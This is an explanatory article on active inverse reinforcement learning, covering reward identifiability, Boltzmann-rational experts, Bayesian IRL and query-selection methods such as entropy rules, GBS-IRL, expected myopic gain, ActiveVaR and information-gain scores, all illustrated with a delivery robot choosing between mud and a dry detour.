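# Active inverse reinforcement learning and asking for demonstrations at chosen states

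## What it means for a learner to ask for a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an expert's goal from the expert's actions. In active IRL, the learner also chooses the situations in which the expert demonstrates. In active imitation learning, the learner chooses the situations too, but copies the expert's actions without inferring a goal. Both use a few definitions from the theory of sequential decisions, which a small example can introduce.

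### A robot, a door and a patch of mud

A delivery robot stands two cells south of a door, with mud in the cell between. It can drive through the mud in two moves or go around over dry ground in four. Elsewhere on the map is a stretch of shallow water. The robot has the map but does not know how much its owner minds mud or water. A human operator does know. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar grid, with lava as a third hazard.

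The robot is the learner (papers also say agent, student or apprentice) and the operator is the expert (also teacher, supervisor or oracle). A state is the situation in which someone must choose an action. In this example, the state is the robot's cell and an action is a move to a neighbouring cell. For a language-model agent, the state is the whole interaction history. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

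A reward function is a numerical score for states or actions that represents what the expert is trying to achieve. Suppose entering the door scores 10, entering mud scores −3 and entering a dry cell scores 0. Later rewards usually count for less, which is called discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each move of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Driving straight gives −3 at once and 10 × 0.9 = 9 one move later, a total of 6. Going around gives 0 for three moves and then 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

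Each of these totals is a Q-value, the total future reward expected from taking an action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. Going around has the higher Q-value, so it is the better choice. Regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one, and a robot that drives through the mud has a regret of 1.29. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one episode. With a horizon of three, the robot could never finish the detour.

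### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning. The learner records the expert's runs and uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each state, without asking the expert for anything more. If the operator always goes around the mud, the robot learns to do the same. But Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is tied to the conditions of its training, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. If a fallen tree blocks the dry path, the cloned policy still turns towards the tree, while a robot that has learned a reward that penalises mud can plan again.

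Cloning also has trouble if the robot slips into the shallow water, where the operator never drove. No recorded example covers that cell, so the robot's next move is close to a guess and may take it further from the states in its data. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets when it acts is called covariate shift, and the damage can grow with the horizon.

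A difficulty specific to IRL is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) therefore begins by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In the example, driving straight is worth 9 minus the penalty for mud, and going around is worth 7.29, so an operator who never errs will go around whenever the penalty is more than 1.71. A penalty of 2 fits the demonstrations as well as a penalty of 200. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that a constant reward makes every action optimal, and so fits any expert.

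*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether this matters depends on how the learned reward is used. If the robot only has to act optimally on the same map, mud penalties of 2 and 200 lead to the same route. If the environment changes, they can lead to different routes. For example, if the dry route grows from four moves to six, its value falls to about 5.9. The robot should then drive straight through the mud if the penalty is 2, but still go around if it is 200.

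### An expert who usually picks the better action

Real operators make mistakes, and most of the methods that infer a reward from people allow for this. The usual assumption is a Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks better actions more often according to the formula

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s, and β expresses how reliably the expert chooses well. Take the two routes, with Q-values of 7.29 and 6. At β = 1 the operator goes around with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.29)), or about 78%. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and at β = 5 the operator goes around 99.8% of the time.

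An expert who errs in this way reveals more about the reward than one who never errs. The flawless operator shows only which route is better, while the Boltzmann-rational operator also shows by how much, through how often they choose each route. With β fixed at 1, choosing the better route 78% of the time points to a mud penalty of about 3 and rules out 200. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a Boltzmann-rational policy is consistent with a smaller class of rewards than an optimal policy is.

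That class is still large, even for someone who knows the expert's probabilities perfectly in every state, mainly because of potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state (zero for states that end the episode) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. In the example, if Φ is 2 for the mud cell and 0 everywhere else, entering mud scores −3 + 1.8 = −1.2, less than half the original penalty, but every move out of the mud loses 2. Driving straight is still worth −1.2 + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 6. The operator would behave identically under both rewards, so no number of demonstrations on this map could distinguish them.

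Cao and colleagues measure the gap by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward table has n × k entries, but the expert's policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one per state, or 25 out of 100 on a five-by-five grid with four moves per cell. The count applies to a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational expert, one who also values keeping choices random. For the same kind of expert, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that shaping never changes behaviour, and cites earlier results showing that shaping is the only ambiguity left. The ambiguity arises because an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the expert's choice reflects only the sum.

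The noise level adds a further ambiguity, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the formula's output unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, also describes this trade-off. Researchers therefore commonly treat β as known, as Bajgar and colleagues do. This assumption is convenient but strong. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. The formula also uses a single β for all states, which assumes that the operator is as reliable in an unfamiliar place chosen by the robot as on a familiar route.

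### Weighing candidate rewards

If several rewards fit the expert's behaviour, the learner can keep them all and assign each a probability, as Ramachandran and Amir propose in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They motivate this with a four-state problem in which the expert keeps returning to one state. From there, chance determines which of three states comes next. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the behaviour, so a single best guess would hide the uncertainty.

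Their method is Bayes' rule applied to rewards:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R).

The last factor is the prior, the probability of reward R before any demonstration. The factor before it is the product of the probabilities that the Boltzmann-rational formula gives to the observed actions. Suppose the robot considers only two mud penalties, 3 and 1, and starts with 50% on each. Under the higher penalty, the operator goes around with probability 0.78. Under the lower penalty, driving straight is worth 8 and the operator goes around with probability 0.33. If the robot asks once and the operator goes around, the probability of the higher penalty rises to 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.33), about 70%. A second identical answer would raise it to 85%.

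Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner with such a distribution can average the candidate rewards and act optimally for the average. After one answer, the mean penalty for mud is about 2.4 and driving straight is worth 6.6, so the robot goes around. Realistic problems have too many candidates to list, so their algorithm draws samples from the distribution. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered rewards and policies considerably more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier method.

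If two rewards predict the same behaviour in every state, as shaped rewards do, the prior alone determines the robot's preference between them, because every demonstration multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) avoids choosing a prior and instead estimates the full set of rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

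### Choosing what to ask

So far the robot has learned from whatever demonstrations it was given. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner selects its own training examples. According to IEEE's *Active learning*, the premise is that such a learner can reach a given accuracy with substantially fewer labels than one that trains on a random sample.

To choose queries well, the learner needs a measure of its uncertainty, and the standard one is entropy. For candidates with probabilities p, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. Two equally likely mud costs give an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. After the operator has gone around once, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, and the entropy is 0.70 × 0.51 + 0.30 × 1.74, or about 0.88 bits, roughly an eighth of a bit less than before. If the robot had asked in the dry cell next to the door, both candidates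 would have predicted the same answer, and the entropy would have stayed at 1 bit. The robot learns nothing about water from either question. An acquisition function is the score the learner uses to rank possible queries, so that it doesn't spend the expert's time on useless ones.

Methods differ in how freely the learner can choose states. Some let it name any state, which Lindner and colleagues consider unrealistic in many applications because a robot has to travel to a place before it can find out what happens there. Their algorithm, AceIRL, plans routes towards the regions where its estimate of the reward is poorest. In the worst case, it needs about as many samples as a method that can jump to any state. IEEE also warns that a learner free to invent its own queries may produce some that a human annotator cannot interpret.

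Imitation methods more often choose among states that the learner has reached, because covariate shift causes harm there. Data from these states is called on-policy. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025), the learner completes whole episodes on its own, then asks the expert about the visited states that are far from any the expert has already labelled.

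Queries also differ in length. In a state query, the learner asks for the expert's action in one chosen state, such as which way the robot should go when it is south of the mud. In a trajectory query, it asks for a whole demonstration from a chosen starting state. Bajgar and colleagues argue that trajectory queries are often more natural for people, who would rather drive in a simulator for a while than annotate many unrelated snapshots. But they give the learner less control, since it chooses only the starting state. If the operator goes around the mud, for example, the demonstration doesn't show the robot what to do once it is stuck there.

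The methods in the following sections differ in which uncertainty the learner tries to reduce, who or what picks the state, and how much work an answer requires of the expert. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish the aim of knowing the reward, which matters to someone studying what motivates mice in a maze, from the aim of having a reliable policy. Once the robot has established that mud costs more than 1.71, further questions can refine its estimate but cannot change the route on this map. The learner's acquisition function may pick the state, the learner may happen to reach it while driving, or a person may see trouble coming and take the controls. Firouzkouhi and colleagues observe that labelling by the expert is often the largest expense in active imitation learning, but a single label and a full demonstration require different amounts of work, so a method that looks efficient when researchers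 count one may look inefficient when they count the other.

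## The first active IRL algorithm: asking where the expert's action is most uncertain

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that a learner with a probability for every candidate reward should ask in the state where those rewards differ most in the expert action they predict. They knew of no earlier paper that applied active learning to IRL, and the survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) also lists theirs among the first approaches. Their learner already knows where each action leads. It starts with a few recorded state-action pairs and may then make a state query anywhere.

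### Why an uncertain reward does not single out a state

In many active learning problems, the learner can query the point where its estimate has the largest variance. That rule has no direct counterpart here, because Ramachandran and Amir's method assigns probabilities to whole reward functions, each of which covers every state. The reward can also be very uncertain at a state where a question would be useless. Lopes and colleagues give the extreme case of a state with only one available action, where the learner can predict the expert's answer even if it knows nothing about the reward.

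They distinguish two reasons why a reward stays uncertain. One is ambiguity that no answer can remove, such as potential shaping. The other is that the learner may not yet know how the expert behaves in some states, which it can find out by asking there. They therefore measure uncertainty about the policy, in five steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior, the distribution over rewards given the demonstrations so far.
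2. Compute the policy that goes with each reward, as a probability for every action in every state.
3. For each state s and action a, divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins and find the share μ(k; s, a) of the N policies whose probability for a falls in bin k.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares and average it over the actions.
5. Ask the expert for an action in the state with the highest average.

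With |A| for the number of actions, the score in step 4 is

U(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μ(k; s, a) log₂ μ(k; s, a).

The bins are there because entropy is a poor measure of uncertainty for a continuous quantity. It can be negative, for example.

In the delivery robot example, suppose the mud penalty is equally likely to be 3 or 1, and there are ten bins. Bajgar and colleagues interpret the policies in step 2 as those of a Boltzmann-rational expert. This expert goes around the mud with probability 0.78 under the higher penalty and 0.33 under the lower. These values fall in different bins, so the entropy for that action is 1 bit. The probabilities of driving straight, 0.22 and 0.67, also fall in different bins, so the cell south of the mud scores 1 bit. The dry cell next to the door scores 0 because each action's probabilities under the two penalties share a bin, so the robot asks for a demonstration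 south of the mud. If two rewards differed only by shaping, their probabilities would share a bin in every state, and the robot would never ask for a demonstration to distinguish them.

The score ignores how far apart the bins are. If the candidate penalties were 3 and 2.5, the probabilities of going around would be 0.78 and 0.69, and the cell would again score 1 bit. Going around is better under both penalties, so the robot would be asking about a choice it has already settled. Bajgar and colleagues later criticised this fault. With two bins instead of ten, both probabilities would fall in the same bin and the score would be 0.

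### Two ways to sample the rewards

Sampling the rewards takes most of the computation, because the Boltzmann formula needs Q-values and the learner has to solve a complete planning problem to get them for each candidate reward. Lopes and colleagues present two versions of the algorithm.

The first is a Monte Carlo version, which relies on random sampling. It uses Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, which lays a regular grid over the space of possible rewards and steps between neighbouring grid points. The sampler accepts or rejects each step according to the ratio of the two points' posterior probabilities, so it visits likely rewards more often. Given enough steps, its samples reproduce the whole distribution. If the reward has M parameters, none larger than 1/M, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with M². If the rewards are larger, the bound grows with M⁶e²ᴹ,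 so going from 10 parameters to 20 multiplies it by about 30 billion. Shrinking all the rewards to qualify for the smaller bound leaves the best policy unchanged but, like lowering β, amounts to assuming a less reliable expert.

The second version uses gradient ascent to find a single most likely reward, then samples only near it. To compute the gradient, it treats the best policy as fixed while the reward changes slightly, which is accurate except at rewards where the best action is about to switch. On a grid with 100 states, the Monte Carlo version needed about 12,000 samples, each of which required solving a planning problem. The gradient version needed about 50 gradient steps and 20 samples, or about 70 planning problems.

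The shortcut works best when the distribution has a single peak. If two quite different rewards explain the demonstrations, the learner may sample around only one of them. It then underestimates its uncertainty and may never ask the question that would distinguish them.

### Finding a peak on a line

The simplest example in the 2009 paper has 21 states, the points from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The only actions are a step left and a step right. The reward at point x is θ₁(x − θ₂)², and the learner has to find θ₁ and θ₂. The true reward is −(x − 0.15)², which peaks at 0.15, so the expert always steps towards 0.15. The learner starts out knowing that the expert goes right at the three leftmost points and left at the three rightmost. These six actions show that the reward has a peak between −0.8 and 0.8.

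That range contains 16 gaps between neighbouring points. The exact position of the peak within its gap makes no difference to the best action at any point, so the learner only has to find the right gap. Each question has two possible answers, which means that four questions can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 gaps. Four is therefore the minimum that can guarantee success, and the learner needed exactly four:

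| Point queried | Better action | Gaps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 8 |
| 0.3 | left | 3 |
| 0.1 | right | 2 |
| 0.2 | left | 1 |

Lopes and colleagues observe that the algorithm roughly performs bisection, which halves the search range at every step. It has no explicit halving rule, but it queries near the middle of the remaining range because the sampled rewards disagree most there. The second query was at 0.3, whereas exact bisection would have put it at 0.4, leaving four gaps whatever the answer. An answer of "right" at 0.3 would have left five gaps, and the learner would have needed a fifth question.

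The example also relies on a very reliable expert, since the learner assumed a β of 500. If the discount factor is 0.9, the better action at 0.1 and 0.2 is worth only 0.018 more than the other, but an expert with a β of 500 would choose wrongly only about once in 8,000 times. With a β of 50, the expert would err about 29% of the time at those states and 3% of the time at 0 and 0.3. Bisection leads the learner to the states where the expert's two options are most nearly equal, which is where a Boltzmann-rational expert is least reliable. Copying a wrong move there loses little reward, but the wrong answer can also mislead the learner about where the peak is.

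A second illustration is the puddle world, a continuous square in which the learner must reach a goal while avoiding a puddle. The learner was given the general form of the reward but not the positions of the goal and the puddle or the size of the reward and the penalty. It queried ten states per round, which clustered around the goal and the puddle.

### When the choice of question saves labels

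Lopes and colleagues tested whether the method needs fewer demonstrated actions than asking in random states. They ran the gradient version on two square grids with four possible moves and measured how far the learned policy was from the expert's as the number of demonstrated actions grew, averaging the results over 50 trials.

On a 15 by 15 grid, one goal cell held all the reward, and the learner only had to find that cell. The active learner queried ten states per round and reached the same error as random sampling with about a third of the samples. On a 10 by 10 grid, every cell had its own reward between 0 and 1, and the learner queried two states per round. The active learner had no apparent advantage on this grid, and the paper concludes that the extra computation outweighed any small gain.

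The two grids differ in how much the learner can infer about other cells from an answer in one cell. The first grid has 225 possible goals. If an expert who never errs moves north from the middle cell, the goal must lie in one of the seven rows above, which leaves 105 candidates. The learner can also infer that north is a best move from every cell in the middle row and below.

In the second grid, a suitable set of rewards can produce any policy, and there are 4¹⁰⁰ ways to assign one of four moves to each of 100 cells. Identifying one of these policies takes 200 bits of information, and each answer gives at most 2 bits because it names one of four moves. If all the policies are equally likely, an answer in one cell gives no information about any other. The learner then needs one answer from each of the 100 cells, in any order. Bajgar and colleagues note that one answer per cell is also enough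 if the expert never errs. Choosing questions carefully helps only by avoiding repeat questions about the same cell.

This explanation is slightly too strong for the experiment. Giving each cell an independent reward doesn't make all policies equally likely, because one very rewarding cell attracts the expert from the cells around it. The learner also estimated its uncertainty from only 40 sampled rewards near one peak of a 100-dimensional distribution, and this coarse sample may have hidden some of the possible gain.

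The prior can also supply the structure that links one state to another. Lopes and colleagues mention priors that favour equal rewards in different states. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*. Their learner assumes that the expert pursues a series of subgoals and that nearby states tend to share one. They generated random problems with 100 states and 10 actions, in which the expert chose the best action 90% of the time.

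They compared random questions with three acquisition functions over 200 runs. One was the entropy of the predicted action, one was the probability that the most likely action is wrong, and one favoured states where the two most likely actions were nearly tied. Unlike the binned score, all three first average the candidates' predictions into a single probability for each action. Learning was faster with all three than with random questions.

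### From bisection to generalized binary search

*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) develops the bisection idea into an algorithm with a proven bound on the number of questions. The algorithm builds on generalized binary search, which *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses for questions with two possible answers. The learner starts with N hypotheses, exactly one of which is correct, and each hypothesis predicts the answer to every question. It then repeatedly asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly and discards those that predicted the wrong answer. If the hypotheses are possible thresholds on a line, this is ordinary bisection and takes about log₂ N questions.

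An even split may not exist, however. Nowak gives the example of N separate intervals on a line, where the learner can only ask whether a chosen point lies in the correct interval. Each "no" rules out a single interval, so no method can do better than checking them one by one. If the learner could ask whether the correct interval lies in a chosen half of the line, log₂ N questions would again suffice. The saving therefore depends on both the hypotheses and the questions available.

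Melo and Lopes call their algorithm GBS-IRL. It draws a finite list of candidate rewards and works out the best action in every state under each one. Learning the reward then becomes a classification problem in which the actions are the classes. For a candidate h, let h(s, a) be +1 if a is the best action in state s and −1 if it is not, and let p(h) be the candidate's current probability. The score of a state is

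W(s) = maxₐ Σₕ p(h) h(s, a),

and the learner asks in the state where W is lowest. If the candidates that favour the most popular action hold a share q of the probability, W equals 2q − 1, so the learner asks where the leading action has the least support. Because the score depends only on which action is best, it avoids the useless question about mud penalties of 3 and 2.5. Both candidates favour going around, so W has its maximum value of 1.

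The proof requires one exception to this rule. Two groups of states can have different leading actions even when only one candidate's prediction differs between them, if that candidate holds much of the probability. If both leading actions also have strong enough support, the learner chooses one of the two groups by a coin flip and asks there.

### What noise does to the search

If the expert sometimes errs, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the correct hypothesis. A simple remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If the expert errs 10% of the time, Nowak's bound calls for asking each question 28 times to be 95% sure that a four-question search succeeds, for a total of 112 answers. The calculation assumes that errors are independent across repetitions, which is implausible when a person has misunderstood the situation and would give the same wrong answer each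 time.

A better remedy is never to discard anything. After each answer, the learner raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers that of the others, so the correct hypothesis can recover from an occasional mistake. GBS-IRL does this. Melo and Lopes prove that it identifies the correct candidate with probability at least 1 − δ after

t ≥ (1/λ) log(N/δ)

questions, where N is the number of candidates and log is the natural logarithm. The rate λ is the product of two factors, ε and the smaller of (1 − c)/2 and 1/4. The number c describes how well the available questions can split the candidates. It is close to 1 when they split badly, and for Nowak's separate intervals it is 1 − 2/N. The factor ε shrinks as the expert becomes less reliable. With two actions and the most favourable settings, it works out at 1 − 2√(α(1 − α)), where α is the expert's highest error rate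 in any state.

Suppose there are 500 candidates, c is at most 0.5 and the required confidence is 95%. The bound is about 37 questions for an expert who almost never errs, 92 for one who errs 10% of the time and 440 for one who errs 30% of the time. At 50%, the answers carry no information and there is no bound. The number of candidates affects the bound much less than the expert's error rate does. At a 10% error rate, doubling the list to 1,000 candidates adds only seven questions.

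The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The correct reward is on the list.
- Every candidate has exactly one best action in each state.
- The learner assumes a higher error rate than the expert's true one.
- It is possible to get from any group of states to any other by steps that each change the prediction of only one candidate.

The last condition, which Nowak calls being 1-neighborly, fails if the list contains every possible policy. Melo and Lopes conclude that active learning can then bring only a negligible improvement, which agrees with the result on the 10 by 10 grid.

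The condition that each state has a single best action also fails often, since two routes across a grid may be equally short. With ties, c can reach 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. For such cases, Melo and Lopes offer a version that aims to find only one of the best actions in each state. They also suggest asking whether a particular action is best in a particular state. That question has only two answers, so Nowak's original method applies directly.

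In the experiments, the learner had 500 candidate rewards and an expert who erred 10% of the time, and results were averaged over 200 trials. In a driving simulation with five lanes and 16,875 states, the learner singled out the correct reward after about 10 questions. In a maze of nine rooms and 900 cells, it took about 20. The maze was harder despite its smaller size, probably because its reward was zero everywhere except at the goal. Many candidates with similarly sparse rewards would then prescribe the same moves over large parts of the maze. The number of questions depends on how many candidates the learner must separate and how often their predictions differ, so the number of states is a poor guide to it.

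These counts are encouraging, but the theorem does not cover the experiments. Several actions were often equally good, and the learner knew the expert's exact error rate. Under these conditions, λ is zero and the bound is infinite. The list of 500 candidate rewards also always included the correct one. A learner that draws its candidates at random could not count on that in a problem with 16,875 states.

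Melo and Lopes compared GBS-IRL mainly with two other active methods, so the main trials don't show how many questions it saves over random sampling. Imitation query-by-committee queries the state where the candidates' votes on the best action have the highest entropy. It performed almost as well as GBS-IRL in the driving simulation and the maze, but fell behind on random problems with 50 or 100 states as the number of actions grew. Expected myopic gain estimates how much information each possible answer would bring. On problems with 10 states, it was slightly less accurate than GBS-IRL and took many times longer to compute, so they left it out of the larger trials.

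## Choosing queries by possible loss or by information gained

The methods in the previous section query states where the candidate rewards imply different expert actions. They don't consider how bad a mistake there would be or whether the learner is likely to reach those states. Later methods score a query by the loss it could prevent or by the information it is expected to provide. Which score is better depends on whether the learner needs to know the reward or only to act well.

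### Expected myopic gain

One approach is to estimate how much an answer would improve the learner's plan. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, introduced this score in 2010 for questions about rewards and about the effects of actions. In 2011, Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, extended it to state queries. The score of a question about state s is

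EMG(s) = Σₐ P(a | s) × [V(new plan) − V(old plan)],

where P(a | s) is the learner's current probability that the expert will answer a. V is the value of a plan from the learner's current position, given what the learner would believe after that answer.

Suppose the delivery robot is south of the mud and assigns equal probability to mud penalties of 3 and 1. Driving straight is worth 7 on average and going around is worth 7.29, so the robot plans to go around. If it asks and the operator goes around, the plan doesn't change and the gain is 0. If the operator drives straight, which has a 44% chance, the probability of the higher penalty falls to 24%. Driving straight is then worth 7.51, and changing the plan gains 0.22. The expected gain is 0.44 × 0.22, or about 0.10, so the robot should ask only if asking reduces its reward by less than that. If the candidate penalties were 3 and 2.5, no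 answer could change the route and the expected gain would be 0.

Both plans are valued under the updated beliefs because an answer can lower the robot's expected value even when it leads to a better plan. Suppose the operator has driven straight once, so the robot expects 7.51 from driving straight. The robot asks again, and this time the operator goes around. The robot now expects only 7.13 from driving straight, so it switches to the dry route, which it expects to yield 7.29. Compared with the original 7.51, this is a loss of 0.22, which makes asking look harmful. Under the updated beliefs, however, the new plan is better than the old one by 0.16.

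The score is called myopic because it assumes that the learner will ask nothing further. The 2010 paper proves that the score selects the best question if the learner can ask exactly one and never changes its plan afterwards. If the learner can ask more, the score can undervalue a question. For example, if the robot starts out 80% sure of the higher penalty and the operator drives straight, the probability falls to 56%, which is not low enough to change the route. The question therefore scores 0. A second such answer would lower the probability to 29% and the robot would switch routes, but a robot that stops asking when the score reaches 0 would never get that second answer.

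The 2011 paper compared this score with Lopes and colleagues' entropy rule on a puddle world with 441 states and 2,500 candidate rewards. The learner asked up to five questions of an operator who never erred. Expected myopic gain chose the better first question at every discount factor tested, but later results varied:

- At 0.2, rewards far from the start hardly count. Expected myopic gain was better throughout, and the entropy rule did about as well as random questions.
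- At 0.9, expected myopic gain was still ahead on questions two to four.
- At 0.99, the entropy rule was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions.
- At 0.999, expected myopic gain was better again. The long stay at the goal outweighed any penalty on the way, so it concentrated its questions around the goal.

The main drawback of expected myopic gain is computation time, because the learner has to make a new plan for every possible answer. In Cohn and colleagues' implementation, the entropy rule was about 200 times faster at evaluating a question. When both methods had equal time to search through random questions in a driving simulation, the entropy rule found better questions if time was short, and expected myopic gain did better with at least three seconds. A hybrid method matched or beat both. It ranked 16 random questions by entropy, then computed the expected gain of as many as time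 allowed.

### ActiveVaR: asking where the policy could lose most

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid planning for every answer. Their method, ActiveVaR, looks only at how badly the current policy might do. It is named after value-at-risk, a measure from finance of the loss that an investment will exceed only with a small, chosen probability. The method has four steps:

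1. Draw reward functions from the posterior.
2. Compute the best policy π for the single most probable reward.
3. For each state s, compute how much π would lose under each sampled reward if it started from s.
4. Ask for the expert's action in the state where a high percentile of these losses, usually the 95th, is largest.

With V* for the value of the best policy under reward R, the score is

score(s) = VaR₀.₉₅[V*(s; R) − V^π(s; R)].

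The learner stops asking when the highest score falls below a chosen threshold. Earlier active IRL methods had no stopping rule based on performance. Brown and colleagues suggest expressing the loss as a percentage of the best achievable value to make the threshold easier to choose.

Suppose the operator has gone around the mud once. The most probable penalty is now 3, so the robot's policy is to go around. Going around loses nothing if the penalty is 3, but loses 0.71 if it is 1. The lower penalty still has a probability of 30%, so the 95th percentile of the loss is 0.71. After four such answers in a row, that probability is 3%, so the 95th percentile is 0 and the robot stops asking. The rule ignores the size of the losses in the remaining 3%, which could be a serious omission if one were catastrophic.

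In simulated 8 by 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than the entropy rule or random questions. ActiveVaR's advantage over random questions depends on how rare the informative states are. When the learner instead showed the expert its planned route and asked which parts were good, the advantage was small. Brown and colleagues attribute this to rewards so dense that almost any question was informative. In a sparser grid, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

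In another simulation, a robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. At each step it generated 50 random arrangements and asked about the riskiest one. Over 100 trials, its average placement error was lower than with random questions. The 95% bound stayed above the actual worst error and tightened with more demonstrations, so in this task it was a reasonable guide to when to stop.

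Bajgar and colleagues object that the loss from a state may come from a later decision, in which case the learner should ask about that decision instead. In their two-state example, one action in the first state scores 2 and the other −2. Both lead to the second state, where one action scores 10 and the other −10, and the episode ends. The learner knows these numbers but not which action is which.

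With a discount factor of 0.9, the most the policy can lose is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second. ActiveVaR therefore asks in the first state. If the answer is reliable, expected regret averaged over the two starting states falls from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking in the second state would reduce it to 1. Bajgar and colleagues nonetheless consider ActiveVaR a strong option, and their experiments support this.

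### Action entropy over a whole demonstration

Expected myopic gain and ActiveVaR choose single states. For trajectory queries, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023 to add up the uncertainty about the expert's action along the expected route. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the score of a starting state s₀ is

score(s₀) = E[Σₜ H(sₜ)], with H(s) = −Σₐ p(a | s) log₂ p(a | s).

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, averaged over the candidate rewards, and the expectation is over the routes the expert might take. A demonstration scores highly if it passes through many states where the expert's action is hard to predict, which seems sensible if unpredictable actions are informative.

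But an action can be unpredictable because the learner doesn't know the reward or because the expert chooses partly at random, and H counts both. With mud penalties of 3 and 1 equally likely, the robot predicts a 56% chance that the operator will go around, so H is 0.99 bits. If the robot knew the penalty, the operator's choice would still have an average entropy of 0.83 bits. Seeing the choice therefore gives the robot an average of only 0.16 bits of information about the reward.

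Bajgar and colleagues built a 6 by 6 grid with a "jail" cell that the expert can never leave. All five actions there have the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks each with probability 0.2. The entropy of the expert's action is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, which is the maximum for five actions, and it stays the same however many demonstrations the learner sees. Every step of a demonstration that starts in jail adds another 2.32 bits, so the learner always asks for one there and learns nothing. The single-state version would likewise keep choosing a terminal state, where actions have no effect.

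The entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues avoids this fault. Under every candidate reward, each action in jail has a predicted probability of 0.2, so all the predictions fall in the same bin and the score is 0.

### Knowing the reward or having a reliable policy

Bajgar and colleagues base their own scores on expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce entropy on average. The learner's goal determines which entropy they use. If the goal is to know the reward, they use the entropy of the posterior over rewards.

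If the goal is to act well, the learner needs a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC). For chosen ε and δ, this means that the policy's regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given the current posterior. This is stricter than requiring a high expected value, since a policy can do well on average and still have a sizeable risk of a large loss.

Reward-EIG is the score for learning the reward. With τ for the expert's demonstration and r for the reward, it is

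Reward-EIG(s₀) = E[log₂ p(τ | r, s₀) − log₂ p(τ | s₀)].

To estimate the expected information gain, the learner draws a reward from the posterior and simulates an expert's demonstration from s₀ under that reward. It then divides the demonstration's probability under that reward by its average probability over all the sampled rewards. The score is the average log of this ratio over many draws. In jail, each demonstration has the same probability under every reward, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

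PAC-EIG is the score for choosing queries that help the learner act well. Minimising expected regret directly would mean repeating the whole inference for every possible demonstration, which Bajgar and colleagues consider too much computation. Choosing queries by the information they give about total regret can fail. Suppose the learner knows that one action is worth 0, but doesn't know which of the other two is worth 50 and which is worth −100. It chooses the action worth 0 and knows that its regret is exactly 50. It has nothing more to learn about the size of its regret, even though an answer from the expert could eliminate that regret.

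They therefore use immediate regret, the value lost by taking the learner's action once and acting optimally afterwards. The learner measures it separately against each alternative action:

R(s, a) = max{0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, learner's action)}.

PAC-EIG is then computed as follows:

1. Draw sets of Q-values from the posterior.
2. In each state, give the learner the action that is most often the best one in these samples.
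3. For each sample, compare that action with every alternative. Label it "correct" if R is 0, "approximately correct" if R is above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise.
4. Simulate expert demonstrations from each possible starting state, and estimate how much information they give about the labels.

The threshold contains the factor 1 − γ because small losses accumulate. With γ = 0.9, losing 0.01 at every step of an endless run adds up to 0.1.

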